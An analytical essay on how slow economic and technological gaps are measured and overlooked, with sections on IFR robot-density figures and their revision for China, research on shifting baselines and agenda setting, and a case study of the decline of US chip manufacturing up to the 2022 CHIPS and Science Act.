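Modern comparisons of factory automation usually rely on data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association. Its best-known measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The newest figures are for 2025. The densities for that year come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, and the other figures come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The 2024 densities come from IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

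| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Density, 2024 | Density, 2025 | World rank by density, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 | 193 | 19 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 | 323 | 8 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 | 452 | 4 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 | 1,066 | 1 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 | 469 | 3 |

China has the most factory robots, and it installed 59% of the world's new ones in 2025. It had about 2 million in 2024, and adding the 2025 installations brings that to roughly 2.3 million, out of a world stock of 5 million. Japan came second in 2024 with about 450,000, ahead of Germany and South Korea. Based on its robot density, the United States has an estimated 400,000.

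Until recently, IFR ranked China near the top on robot density too. *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) reported that China had 322 robots per 10,000 workers and had passed the United States for the first time. Two years later, IFR ranked China third in the world for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 429 in Germany, 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States (Wiley Industry News, 2024). In *Robot Installed in US Auto Industry Up by Double Digits* (2025), IFR contrasted China's third place with America's tenth.

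### The overtaking that didn't happen

IFR overstated China's robot density because it undercounted workers, not because it overcounted robots. Ameliakmichael inferred the workforce IFR had used for several countries by dividing the number of robots by the published density. The results were sensible for the United States and Japan. For China the result was about 37 million, a number that IFR's president also gave in *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. This is close to a figure in China's statistical yearbook that covers only "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

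The choice of workforce decides the ranking. The table divides the same 1.76 million robots, China's stock in 2023, by each of these numbers.

| Workers counted | Number of workers | Robots per 10,000 workers | Compared with the US figure of 295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban non-private units | about 37 million | 470 | 59% higher |
| All employees | 105 million | 167 | 43% lower |
| Employees and the self-employed | 123 million | 143 | 52% lower |

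In April 2026 IFR adopted new employment data and put China's robot density at 166 for 2024, in 22nd place. Ameliakmichael noted that this is close to the essay's figure of 167, but the match looks like a coincidence. The two numbers are for different years, and IFR has probably included the self-employed, since 2 million robots at a density of 166 imply about 120 million workers.

On the new data, China has never passed the United States in robot density, but it may do so soon. From 2024 to 2025 density grew by 16% in China and 5% in the United States, and at those rates China would catch up around 2030. When the revision came out, Jeff Burnstein, president of the American robotics association A3, likewise told The Robot Report that China trails on density but is likely to advance quickly.

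The revision also changed figures for countries that had done nothing to change them. The United States rose two places to eighth in the list for 2024, one of them because China fell. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) reported a record world average of 162. The average for the following year was 132, and in November 2026 IFR announced another record, of 152.

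China's case is the largest but not the only one. South Korea's robot density fell by 13% between the last two reports. The country installed 30,000 robots in 2025, about as many as in other recent years. Its stock can't plausibly have shrunk that much, so the count of workers must have changed. For Singapore, IFR's *Robot race the world's top 10 automated countries* gave a density of 918 in 2019. Later IFR figures show density growing by 13% a year since 2019 to reach 818 in 2024, which implies a 2019 density of only about 440. Müller explains that employment data arrive with a long delay, so IFR often has to use preliminary or estimated figures and correct them later. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1000 employees* lists the sources behind the older series, and they differ from country to country.

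Even with perfect employment data, robot density can make a country look more automated when its industry is shrinking. If the country keeps the same number of robots but loses 5% of its factory workers, its density rises by 5.3%, even if some of those workers lost their jobs because their factories closed.

Ranking countries by robots per dollar of manufacturing output changes the order again. China has about five times as many robots as the United States, while its manufacturing value added is between one and a half and two times as large, according to World Bank figures. China therefore has far more robots per dollar of value added. It has few robots per worker partly because its factories employ so many people for each dollar they produce.

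Robot counts also have weaknesses. For every country except Japan, IFR estimates the stock by adding up the installations of the past 12 years, which assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years. Müller reports that an older survey suggested a life closer to 15 years, while cheap modern robots may last less than five. Assuming a shorter life for cheap robots would lower the estimated stock most in countries that buy many of them. IFR also counts only programmable arms that move in at least three axes, so a workshop automated only with numerically controlled lathes, the technology at the centre of the contest with Japan, has a robot density of zero.

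### Cars, electronics and the ranking

Carmakers use far more robots per worker than most other manufacturers, so a country's robot density depends heavily on what it makes. Suppose two countries have the same technology, with 1,300 robots per 10,000 workers in car factories and 150 in other factories. If 15% of factory workers in one country make cars, its overall density is 0.15 × 1,300 + 0.85 × 150, or about 323. If the share is 6% in the other, its density is 219. The first looks 47% more automated only because a larger share of its factory workers make cars.

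Real figures show the same effect. In *US Robot Density in Car Industry Ranks 7th Worldwide* (2021), IFR reported nearly equal densities in American (1,287), German (1,311) and Japanese (1,248) car factories. Across all manufacturing in 2023, however, American density was about 30% lower than German or Japanese density. The American shortfall is therefore mostly in other industries, which receive about 60% of the country's new robots. The same report gave 938 for Chinese car factories, but that number predates the new employment data and may be too high.

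China's demand is spread more evenly across industries. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics took 27% of the robots installed there in 2025, while the car industry and the metal and machinery industry took about 22% each. In Singapore, by contrast, electronics firms account for at least three-quarters of the robot market, so its second place in the world mostly reflects its semiconductor industry rather than the general level of its manufacturing technology. Comparing countries industry by industry would be more useful than the national ranking.

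### Whether robots predict productivity

The best-known test is *Robots at Work* by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018), which used IFR data for 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They compared industries within each country to see whether output per hour grew faster where robots per hour worked rose more. But an industry may buy robots because it is already thriving, so they looked at which industries had relied most in 1980 on the kinds of task that robots could later do. Those industries had a reason to buy robots that did not depend on how well they were doing.

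Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. That is a large effect, about half the long-run gap between the United States and the EU. They found that the gains diminish as an industry adds more robots. Later papers by other economists, including *Robots at Work? Pitfalls of Industry-Level Data*, found that the results depend a good deal on which industries are in the sample.

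The study supports using robot counts as a measure, because it links growth in robots to growth in productivity. But it compares the two over the same 14 years, so it can't establish which changes first or whether robot counts give early warning. The sample did not include China or Japan.

A country's robot density is a poor guide to the productivity of its whole economy, because most people in rich countries work in services, where industrial robots are rare. South Korea has more than three times America's robot density, and Japan's is 40% higher than America's, yet in 2024 each produced only 62% as much per hour as the United States.

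### Which measures would have given the earliest warning

For Britain, steel tonnage showed the American advance by the mid-1880s, nearly 20 years before the tariff campaign. For machine tools, the import share was the best of the widely available measures and would have raised concern by the late 1970s. Import figures for numerically controlled lathes alone would probably have been even better, because Japanese builders entered the market with these lathes.

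Annual robot installations change before the robot stock or density does. Because IFR's stock is the sum of 12 years of installations, if a country permanently doubles its purchases, its stock completes only half of its eventual rise after six years. Japan installed 19% fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024, but its density still rose. China became the largest buyer of robots in 2013, nine years before IFR announced that China had passed the United States on density. The error in the Chinese employment data also did not affect installation figures, which don't depend on the number of workers.

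Picking the right series is much easier in hindsight. Robot counts in 1980 also moved early, and they encouraged predictions of a lasting Japanese advantage. But Japan's output per hour never caught up with America's and has fallen further behind since 2000. An official in 1980 with figures on both machine tools and robots would have had good reason to worry about each, and no obvious way to tell which worry would prove justified.

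## Why slow trends fail to hold the attention of people and governments

The Reagan administration had good figures on machine tool imports for three years before it decided to act on the American industry's decline. Such a delay could occur because people lose interest in anything that changes slowly, because governments can handle only a few problems at once, or because politicians gain nothing by acting. The best evidence on loss of interest comes from research on the weather.

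### How soon unusual weather becomes normal

A shifting baseline is the tendency to judge the present against recent experience, so that accumulated change looks normal. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed over 2 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States to find out how recent that experience is. For each county and week, it compared the number of posts containing words from a list of weather terms with how far the temperature departed from the local 1981–90 average. Gizmodo reported that people posted more about the weather when hot weeks were hotter than usual and cold weeks were colder than usual, but posted less when a summer week was unusually cool.

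Researchers can estimate what weather people consider normal because temperatures have changed at different rates in different places and seasons. Among counties with weeks that were equally hot by the standards of the 1980s, people commented less on the heat where it had recurred for several years running. If they had judged those weeks against the 1980s, they would have commented equally everywhere. Frances Moore told Popular Science (*Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*) that people's reaction starts to fade after two years of repetition and is gone after eight. People's sense of normal weather therefore seems to rest on roughly the past two to eight years.

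People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures but were still uncomfortable in them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still lowered it.

People who compare the present only with the recent past will miss a steady trend, however long it lasts. EU productivity, for example, has slipped relative to the American level by about 0.6 points a year since 2000. Someone who always compared the current level with that of five years earlier would see a slip of about 3 points at any time in that period. The slip would look bigger only if the decline sped up. When Moore and colleagues applied their moving baseline to climate projections, they found that temperatures would barely stand out from normal at any point this century, despite large total warming.

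The study has limits even as evidence about the weather. Hosansky (2019), in *Tweets show how we normalize a changing climate*, notes that it covers only temperature, and that people may not get used to storms and floods as easily. It also did not test whether people who stop remarking on heat change their minds about climate change.

### Did the lake freeze?

People may notice the same trend if they see it in another form. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people that compared temperature charts with yes-or-no data. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes the set-up. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters, where people skate on the lake. One group saw a chart of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen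 in each of those winters. Both groups rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

The average rating was 6.6 with the temperature chart and 7.5 with the lake chart. Data from five real lakes gave a similar difference, 6.7 against 7.8. The overall effect was moderate for a change of chart (*d* = 0.40, or 0.4 standard deviations). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake chart would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperature chart about 61% of the time.

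Liu and colleagues used computer modelling and further experiments to find out why. They argue that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of a sudden shift. Suppose winters warm steadily by one degree every 20 years, individual winters vary by about a degree around that trend, and the lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below zero.

| Year | Trend temperature | Chance that the lake freezes |
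|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 °C | 98% |
| 20 | −1 °C | 84% |
| 40 | 0 °C | 50% |
| 60 | +1 °C | 16% |
| 80 | +2 °C | 2% |

The temperature chart has a gentle slope with a lot of scatter. The lake chart has a long run of frozen winters, a mixed period and a long run of open water, so viewers tend to divide it into a before and an after. In a follow-up experiment, 73% of those who saw yes-or-no data reported a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who reported such a point also rated the impact higher.

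For technology, the closest equivalent to the frozen lake is one country overtaking another, which either has or has not happened. Rankings may therefore get attention that a widening percentage gap does not. But a yes-or-no measure discards most of the information in the data, and a small error can reverse the answer, as it did when the IFR reported that China had passed the United States in robot density. The experiments also measured only how people rated a town's problem, not whether they would support spending money on it.

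### Growth that compounds

People also tend to underestimate growth that builds on itself, an error known as exponential growth bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 study in which Americans guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants were not simply guessing low.

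In another of these experiments, all participants read the current number of cases and learned that it was doubling every three days. They then estimated the number 15 days later, when five doublings would have multiplied it by 32. Those who first made four intermediate estimates gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. The group that made intermediate estimates was also more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

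The tendency to treat compound growth as linear probably explains little about why people overlook slow gaps. If one economy grows a percentage point faster than another for 25 years, straight-line arithmetic gives a gap of 25% and compounding gives 28%. The error becomes serious when something doubles every year or two, as a new technology's performance sometimes does.

### How a problem reaches a government's agenda

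Even a problem that everyone understands can wait years for a government to take it up. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* explains this with three "streams" that run largely independently of each other. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the streams as people coming to see a condition as a problem, specialists working out proposals, and politics changing with elections, lobbying and the public mood. An issue moves onto the agenda when the three coincide, during what Kingdon calls a policy window. Advocates with a proposal ready, known as policy entrepreneurs, try to use the window before it closes.

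Policymakers can also overlook a problem because no one has proposed a solution. Boin and colleagues quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's remark "no solution, no problem". In the machine-tool case, the builders' 1983 petition contained both evidence of a problem and a proposal, so in Kingdon's terms, politics delayed a decision.

A later model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé describes, divides the policy window into an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, and a "decision window", which determines whether it passes. Vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter mainly in the second stage. A government can therefore recognize a technological gap quickly and still fail to pass a response.

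Kingdon thought that problems come to notice through indicators, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events, and that indicators often needed "a little push" from an event. Thomas Birkland later defined focusing events more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals possible harm, that is or could be concentrated in one place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same time.

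A technological gap fits this definition poorly. Its harm may be concentrated, for example in a town that depends on one factory, but it isn't sudden, and specialists usually know about it years before the public. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 is a poor fit, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected a pandemic. Other scholars disagree, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event.

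Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which events will matter. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings get much attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also cite evidence that a single event usually doesn't open a policy window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. There is also no sharp line between indicators and events. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, case counts rose so fast that they had much the same effect as a disaster, but productivity statistics are unlikely ever to have that effect.

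### Why budgets barely move and then jump

If governments need a push to act, their spending should usually change little and occasionally change sharply. The US federal budget follows this pattern. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) examined yearly percentage changes in budget authority, the amounts that Congress allows agencies to commit. They found far more tiny changes, more enormous changes and fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would predict. Statisticians describe this shape by its kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with a sharp peak and fat tails.

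Jones and Baumgartner argue that sudden changes in the world don't by themselves explain sudden jumps in budgets. A government faces many different problems, and the sum of many independent influences of similar weight comes close to a bell curve even when none of them has that shape. When they added up five oddly shaped random series with equal weights, the kurtosis was 2.94, close to the bell curve's 3. When they gave one series 80% of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. They call heavy reliance on one figure "indicator lock", and the Admiralty's habit of counting the battleships of the next two largest fleets is a good example.

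They then built a model with a threshold. Each year brings a signal, the amount by which problems have got worse or better. The government responds fully only if that signal plus the unanswered signals from earlier years exceeds its resistance to change. The table shows a simplified version with a resistance of 3, in which the government does nothing below the threshold and clears the whole backlog once it acts.

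| Year | Signal | Backlog including this year | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The response in year 6 is sudden, but no event that year explains it, and the signal is no larger than in year 1. A shock of 3.5 would have produced the same response in the year it struck. An event in year 5 can also be much smaller than one in year 1 and still trigger a response, which may be why similar disasters have such different effects on policy.

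Partial responses delay the full response. Suppose a government responds fully once the accumulated signal passes 3. With a steady signal of 0.7 a year and no partial response, the total passes 3 in year 5. If the government deals with 40% of each year's signal, only 0.42 a year accumulates, and the total doesn't pass 3 until year 8.

Jones and Baumgartner ran their version of the model for a million periods, with signals drawn at random from a bell curve. With a resistance of 3 and a partial response of 40%, the responses had a kurtosis of 371. The distribution for real budgets had an even sharper peak and fatter tails. The researchers concede that resistance alone cannot fully explain this, and suspect the model needs bandwagons, in which a response gathers support as it grows.

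Sources of resistance in the model include the chance that nobody realises a decision is needed (roughly the recognition lag) and the effort of getting the relevant people to agree (roughly the decision lag). A separate simulation by Jones and Baumgartner suggests that the two reinforce each other. They passed signals with a bell-shaped distribution through a stage that mutes weak signals and magnifies strong ones, which raised the kurtosis from 3 to 36. A second such stage raised it to 977.

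A mix of stable and volatile budget lines could also produce the shape of the budget data. If half of all budget lines typically change by 5% a year and the other half by 20%, and each half follows its own bell curve, the combined changes have a kurtosis of 5.3 without any threshold. Workman and Thomas (2024) report a wider debate about whether a common version of the kurtosis measure suits the theory. Jones and Baumgartner's finding that kurtosis rises with the difficulty of getting a decision through an institution is a better argument for the theory, because mixed budget lines would not obviously produce that pattern. The budget figures are decent evidence that governments respond unevenly, but we can't tell from them whether officials failed to notice a problem or failed to agree on what to do.

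### From the weather to official statistics

The Twitter users relied on memory, whereas an official can look at a chart that goes back to 1950. Economic forecasters do give recent years a lot of weight. In the updating rule that reproduces their productivity forecasts, the average observation behind an estimate is about eight years old, which is at the long end of the range for weather. But forecasters who move their estimate to the new growth rate have recognised the change, rather than forgotten it as Twitter users do when they come to see the new temperature as normal.

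Governments can stop paying attention to a slow trend even after they have recognized it. Once forecasters cut the official growth forecast from 3% to 1.5%, another year of 1.5% growth matches expectations, and no minister has to explain it.

*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both groups underestimated total growth when the yearly rate was above 1%, though experts did so by less. Incentives for accuracy made no difference. The blog post *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes results for a question about growth of 5% a year for 25 years, which gives a total of 238.64%. About nine in ten participants guessed too low, and the quoted figures imply that roughly three-quarters guessed less than 125%, the result of multiplying 5 by 25. This bias may matter less for policy, because officials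 preparing a forecast can calculate the answer and most gaps between rich countries widen by less than 1% a year.

Analysts in government are therefore probably less prone to these errors than the public, and noisy data better explain their slowness. Politicians differ because their attention partly follows the public's. Signé cites a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, which found that attention to AI on social media led attention among US policymakers when the posts were about economics, but not when they were about ethics. If voters get used to a gap within a few years, the politicians who depend on them may also stop paying attention to it, even if they receive accurate reports.

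### Officials who notice and have little to gain

The rival explanation is that politicians see the gap clearly but have no reason to act on it. Boin and colleagues suggest that elected leaders may choose to ignore problems that will outlast their term, but do not test this claim. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have argued that voters judge a government mainly on the economy in the election year, which would give leaders more reason to ignore such problems.

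Suppose a policy closes a gap of one percentage point in growth evenly over ten years. In its fourth year it adds 0.4 points to growth, while US productivity growth varies by about a point from year to year even in calm periods. The variation that hides the gap from officials also hides the policy's early results from voters, though voters notice any new taxes straight away.

Elections can't explain much of the recognition lag, because people who don't face voters have also been slow to notice gradual change. Private forecasters took years to recognise changes in US productivity. German leaders seem to have recognised changes in the balance of power late, even though the chancellors of Imperial Germany answered to the emperor rather than to parliament. Elections may explain more of the decision lag. Reagan agreed to seek limits on machine-tool imports in his second term, when he could not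 stand again, which fits this explanation loosely. But he did so 18 months after his re-election, and a government wary of protection had other reasons to hesitate.

Politicians can also try to win votes by talking about a slow decline. Joseph Chamberlain did so in 1903, when British exports were still growing. But his proposed tariffs included a duty on imported grain, which would have raised the price of bread at once, while any benefit to industry was years away. The free traders won the 1906 general election by a landslide.

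## Chip manufacturing in the United States, 1990 to 2022: early warnings and a late response

The decline of American chip manufacturing is a good test of whether governments fail to notice a gradual gap or notice it and fail to act, because the warnings were written down. Between 2003 and 2005, a national research body, a senator and a Pentagon advisory board all wrote that chip factories were moving abroad. Congress did not approve funding to bring them back until the summer of 2022.

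### How the share fell

*Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020) puts the US share of the world's chip-making capacity at 37% in 1990 and 12% in 2020. The figures cover every chip factory, or fab, on American soil, including foreign-owned ones.

| Year | US share of world capacity | Yearly growth over the previous decade, US | Yearly growth over the previous decade, world |
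|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 37% | | |
| 2000 | 19% | 12.8% | 20.2% |
| 2010 | 13% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 2020 | 12% | 4.0% | 4.9% |

The share fell by 1.8 percentage points a year in the 1990s, 0.6 in the 2000s and 0.1 in the 2010s, compared with an average of 0.8 over the whole period. Nearly three-quarters of the decline had happened by 2000, before any of the warnings described below.

American capacity grew the whole time, but from 1990 to 2020 it grew only about eightfold while world capacity grew about 25-fold. The American share therefore fell to about a third of its 1990 level. Varas and colleagues point out that the industry never had a big wave of shutdowns, so few factory closures drew attention to the decline in share.

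The 1990 figure, an American share of 37%, is the weakest in the series. The chart leaves out fabs that used wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) less than 8 inches across, as most fabs still did in 1990. It gives Europe 44% and Japan 19%, which leaves nothing for South Korea, already a large maker of memory chips. The share for Japan looks low, since Japanese firms were then selling about half the world's chips. In the trade magazine Bits&Chips, van Gerven argues that Europe's collapse from 44% never happened. Evertiq reports European industry figures in which Japan's share falls from 40% to under 20%, which is also hard to reconcile with 19% in 1990. The true American share in 1990 could have been well below 37%, though NIST, the US government's standards agency, repeats that figure.

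The later data points are more reliable because the larger wafers were standard by 2000. The share fell by seven percentage points between 2000 and 2020, and six of those points were lost by 2010. From either starting date, most of the fall happened before 2010.

Varas and colleagues, who produced the series, worked for the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade association. They said their report made no policy recommendations. But *Turning the Tide for Semiconductor Manufacturing in the U.S* (2020), the association's own summary, called for federal grants and tax breaks of $20–50 billion and urged the country to "act now". The Boston Consulting Group estimated that $50 billion would get 19 advanced fabs built in ten years, about twice as many as with no new money. The association's interest in subsidies does not make the figures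 wrong, but it is an obvious reason to start the chart in 1990.

### Healthy sales and a shrinking leading edge

From the later 1990s, American firms took about half of the world's chip revenue. Varas and colleagues give a range of 45–50% for the whole 30 years, but that is too high for 1990, when Japanese firms led the market and the American share was nearer 40%. The American share of sales therefore rose in the decade when the share of capacity fell fastest. Sales figures are based on where a firm has its headquarters and capacity figures on where the factory is, so a chip that a Californian firm designs and a Taiwanese factory makes adds to American sales and Taiwanese capacity. Anyone in Washington who followed sales would have seen an industry regain the world lead and keep it.

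Some of the lost capacity reflects a broader trend. According to Varas and colleagues, the US share of world manufacturing fell from 25–30% in the 1990s to 17% in 2018. Chips did worse than average, but some industries did far better, such as aerospace, where the United States still accounted for 49% of world manufacturing.

The clearest warning came from leading-edge capacity, the capacity of fabs that can make the smallest circuits of the day. In *The case for heating up a chip race* (2006), a United Press International article, a spokesman for the trade association put the American share at 15%, down from 35% five years earlier. That is four points a year, almost seven times as fast as the fall in the share of all capacity during that decade. The measure moves early because the definition of "leading edge" tightens every year or two, so a country that stops building new fabs soon has none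 that qualify. It also fluctuates more than total capacity. By 2019, according to a later report from the same consultancy and trade association, Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for logic chips (the kind that compute) below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 8%. These figures slightly overstate the two countries' lead, since Intel's 10-nanometre chips were about as dense as what its rivals called 7-nanometre.

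### Why the factories went elsewhere

Most chip firms once designed and made their own products. From the late 1980s a growing number gave up manufacturing and sent their designs to foundries, which make chips under contract for many customers. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), was founded in 1987. Wessner (2004) told Congress in *Offsets* that Taiwan's government put about $100 million into TSMC and later sold the stock for $400 million.

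Firms made this choice mainly because of the cost of a fab. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) put a full-scale plant at nearly $3 billion. Written off over five years, that comes to $600 million a year, whether the plant is busy or idle. A foundry spreads that cost over all its customers. Design firms without fabs also had better financial results than traditional chipmakers, which put pressure on those chipmakers to follow.

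Foundries explain only part of the decline. Varas and colleagues found that dedicated foundries had 38% of world capacity in 2020, and that only 7% of this was in the United States. But firms that still made their own chips had only 14% of their capacity there. The country was also strongest in slower-growing products, with 30% of the capacity for analog chips and similar parts, compared with 12% for logic and 4% for memory.

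Foreign governments influenced where companies built new fabs. The Defense Science Board reported that Taiwan gave chipmakers five-year tax holidays, and that Japan let them write off up to 88% of the cost of equipment in the first year, compared with 20% in the United States. Germany offered the American firm AMD about $545 million towards a $2.5 billion plant in Dresden. By 2020, Varas and colleagues estimated, building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. They attributed 40–70% of the difference to government incentives. On those numbers, a fab that cost $10 billion to build and run for ten years in Taiwan would cost $13 billion in the United States, and would still cost $10.9 to $11.8 billion if the United States matched Taiwan's incentives.

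### The warnings of 2003 to 2005

In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Securing the Future* after a study led by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. The report described large research programmes in Asia and Europe at a time when American support was shrinking. *New Challenges for U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its yearly spending on microelectronics from about $350 million to $55 million during the 1990s.

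The Council's main request was small: full funding for the Focus Centers, a group of university research centres that government and industry paid for jointly. According to the magazine article, this inexplicably "has not happened". The Council was unsure about the factories themselves. In the findings that Wessner reprinted, it described the long-term effects of the foundry model as unclear, acknowledged that the model had helped American design firms, and asked for better data. The Council had some reason to be calm, since American firms had averaged half of world chip sales over the previous six years, according to the National Academies.

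Joseph Lieberman, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, was not calm at all. In June 2003 Lieberman (2003), in *National Security Aspects of the Global Migration of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, told the Senate that the loss of chip manufacturing would become "essentially irreversible" without action "in the next few months". He proposed:

- trade action against China, which charged 17% value-added tax on imported chips but in effect only 3% on chips made in China
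- tax incentives for new American fabs
- fabs that several firms would own and run together, under an existing waiver of antitrust law
- more research money and more engineering graduates
- long-term defence contracts with American fabs

He added that the contracts alone would not be enough, because the armed forces needed a strong commercial industry to buy from.

Two of these proposals moved quickly. The United States challenged the Chinese tax at the World Trade Organization in March 2004, and China agreed that July to drop the discount. The defence contracts also went ahead. But Congress did not enact the tax incentives, which would have done most to get fabs built, until 2022.

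Lieberman's deadline of a few months probably hurt his case. When it passed, American firms still had about half of the world's chip sales, so by 2005 people who had doubted him in 2003 had more reason for doubt. He also expected most of the factories to go to China. China's share of world capacity rose from about 2% in 2000 to 15% in 2020, but foreign firms owned three-quarters of that capacity, and the most advanced production went to Taiwan and South Korea.

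In February 2005, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, reported that it expected the United States to have 16 of the world's 59 chip factories for 12-inch wafers, then the newest kind, by the end of that year. At most three of those 16 could make secret military chips. The board worried about sabotage as well as supply, because no test can reliably find a hidden circuit in a finished chip, so a buyer has to trust the factory. Its task force wrote that the movement of chip manufacturing abroad would have counted as a triumph for an enemy's strategy if Americans had not done so much to cause it themselves.

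The board wanted a "broad national effort" to offset foreign incentives. This meant enforcing trade and patent rules, paying for more university research, tightening export controls on chip-making equipment, and finding cheaper ways to make chips in small numbers. The board also suggested that the federal government work out how to help states with their incentive packages, but did not ask for anything like the later federal grants for factories.

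One member of the task force, Thomas Hartwick, wrote a minority report. He agreed with the majority about chip security and having a trusted foundry. But he saw no business case for financial support to an industry he called "healthy, robust and very profitable", and he thought the Pentagon should weigh costs and benefits as it does for other programmes. He had seen the same evidence as the majority but thought the country should not pay to change the trend.

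The phrase "creeping crisis" comes from Craig Barrett, then chief executive of Intel, who used it at a Washington briefing on 16 February 2005. He added that this was "not something that the American psyche responds well to", according to *America's S&T Leadership At Risk, Group Warns* (2005), a news item from the American Institute of Physics. Barrett was speaking about American science in general, and the coalition that held the briefing wanted more federal money for basic research. Congress passed a law in 2007 that promised large increases, but later budgets fell short of them. Harada (2010) later applied the remark to chip factories in *Semiconductor Technology and U.S. National Security*, a student paper at the Army War College. The paper argued that the Soviet satellite Sputnik had jolted the country in 1957, but that nothing comparable had happened with chips, "just a steady quiet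 migration".

### The Trusted Foundry Program

The Pentagon did act to protect its own chip supply. In October 2003, four months after Lieberman's speech, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz set out a strategy for trusted chips. Under the Trusted Foundry Program, which followed in 2004, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency paid IBM to make sensitive chips at its American fabs, with security clearances for staff and a record of how each part was made.

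The contract could run for up to ten years, with the government deciding each year whether to renew. Under its "take or pay" terms, the government bought a fixed amount of access in advance and lost whatever it had not used by the end of the year. In return, IBM had to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process, so that makers of missiles or radars could stock up on parts.

The programme solved the immediate problem at modest cost. The National Security Agency's own fab had become obsolete, and updating it would have been ruinously expensive. But the programme could not have kept the chip industry in the country. The Defense Science Board cited a rough estimate that the military needed $300–400 million worth of custom chips a year. That was less than 0.2% of world chip sales, which were about $214 billion in 2004, so the military had little influence over where firms built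 their fabs. The board called the programme a good start and a temporary measure, and five years later Harada called it a short-term fix.

The contract may also have made a wider response less likely, because once the Pentagon had a supplier, the most persuasive argument for helping the industry, national security, became less urgent. This is a guess, though, and the Defense Science Board kept asking for more after the contract was in place.

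### From 2017 to the CHIPS and Science Act

In the 2010s the American share of capacity hardly moved, yet policy changed completely within about five years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | President Obama's science advisers warn that Chinese industrial policy threatens the American chip industry |
| August 2018 | GlobalFoundries, the Pentagon's trusted supplier, stops developing leading-edge chips |
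| May 2019 | The Trump administration restricts sales of American technology to the Chinese firm Huawei |
| May 2020 | TSMC announces plans for a fab in Arizona |
| June 2020 | Members of both parties introduce the CHIPS for America Act |
| January 2021 | Congress authorises the programme in a defence bill but provides no money |
| Early 2021 | A shortage of chips halts production at car factories |
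| June 2021 | The Senate votes for about $52 billion |
| August 2022 | President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act |

The act provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories, plus a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing. This was close to the top of the range the trade association had asked for in 2020.

Rivalry with China is the best explanation for the change. It came first, and it explains why 17 Republican senators voted in 2022 for an idea that had got nowhere in 2006, when the United Press International article noted that Washington offered no incentives for fabs. The law itself also supports this explanation, because it bars firms that take the grants from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. The restrictions on Huawei had also shown Washington how much harm a government can do by cutting off a rival's chips, and it was easy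 to imagine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan doing the same to the United States.

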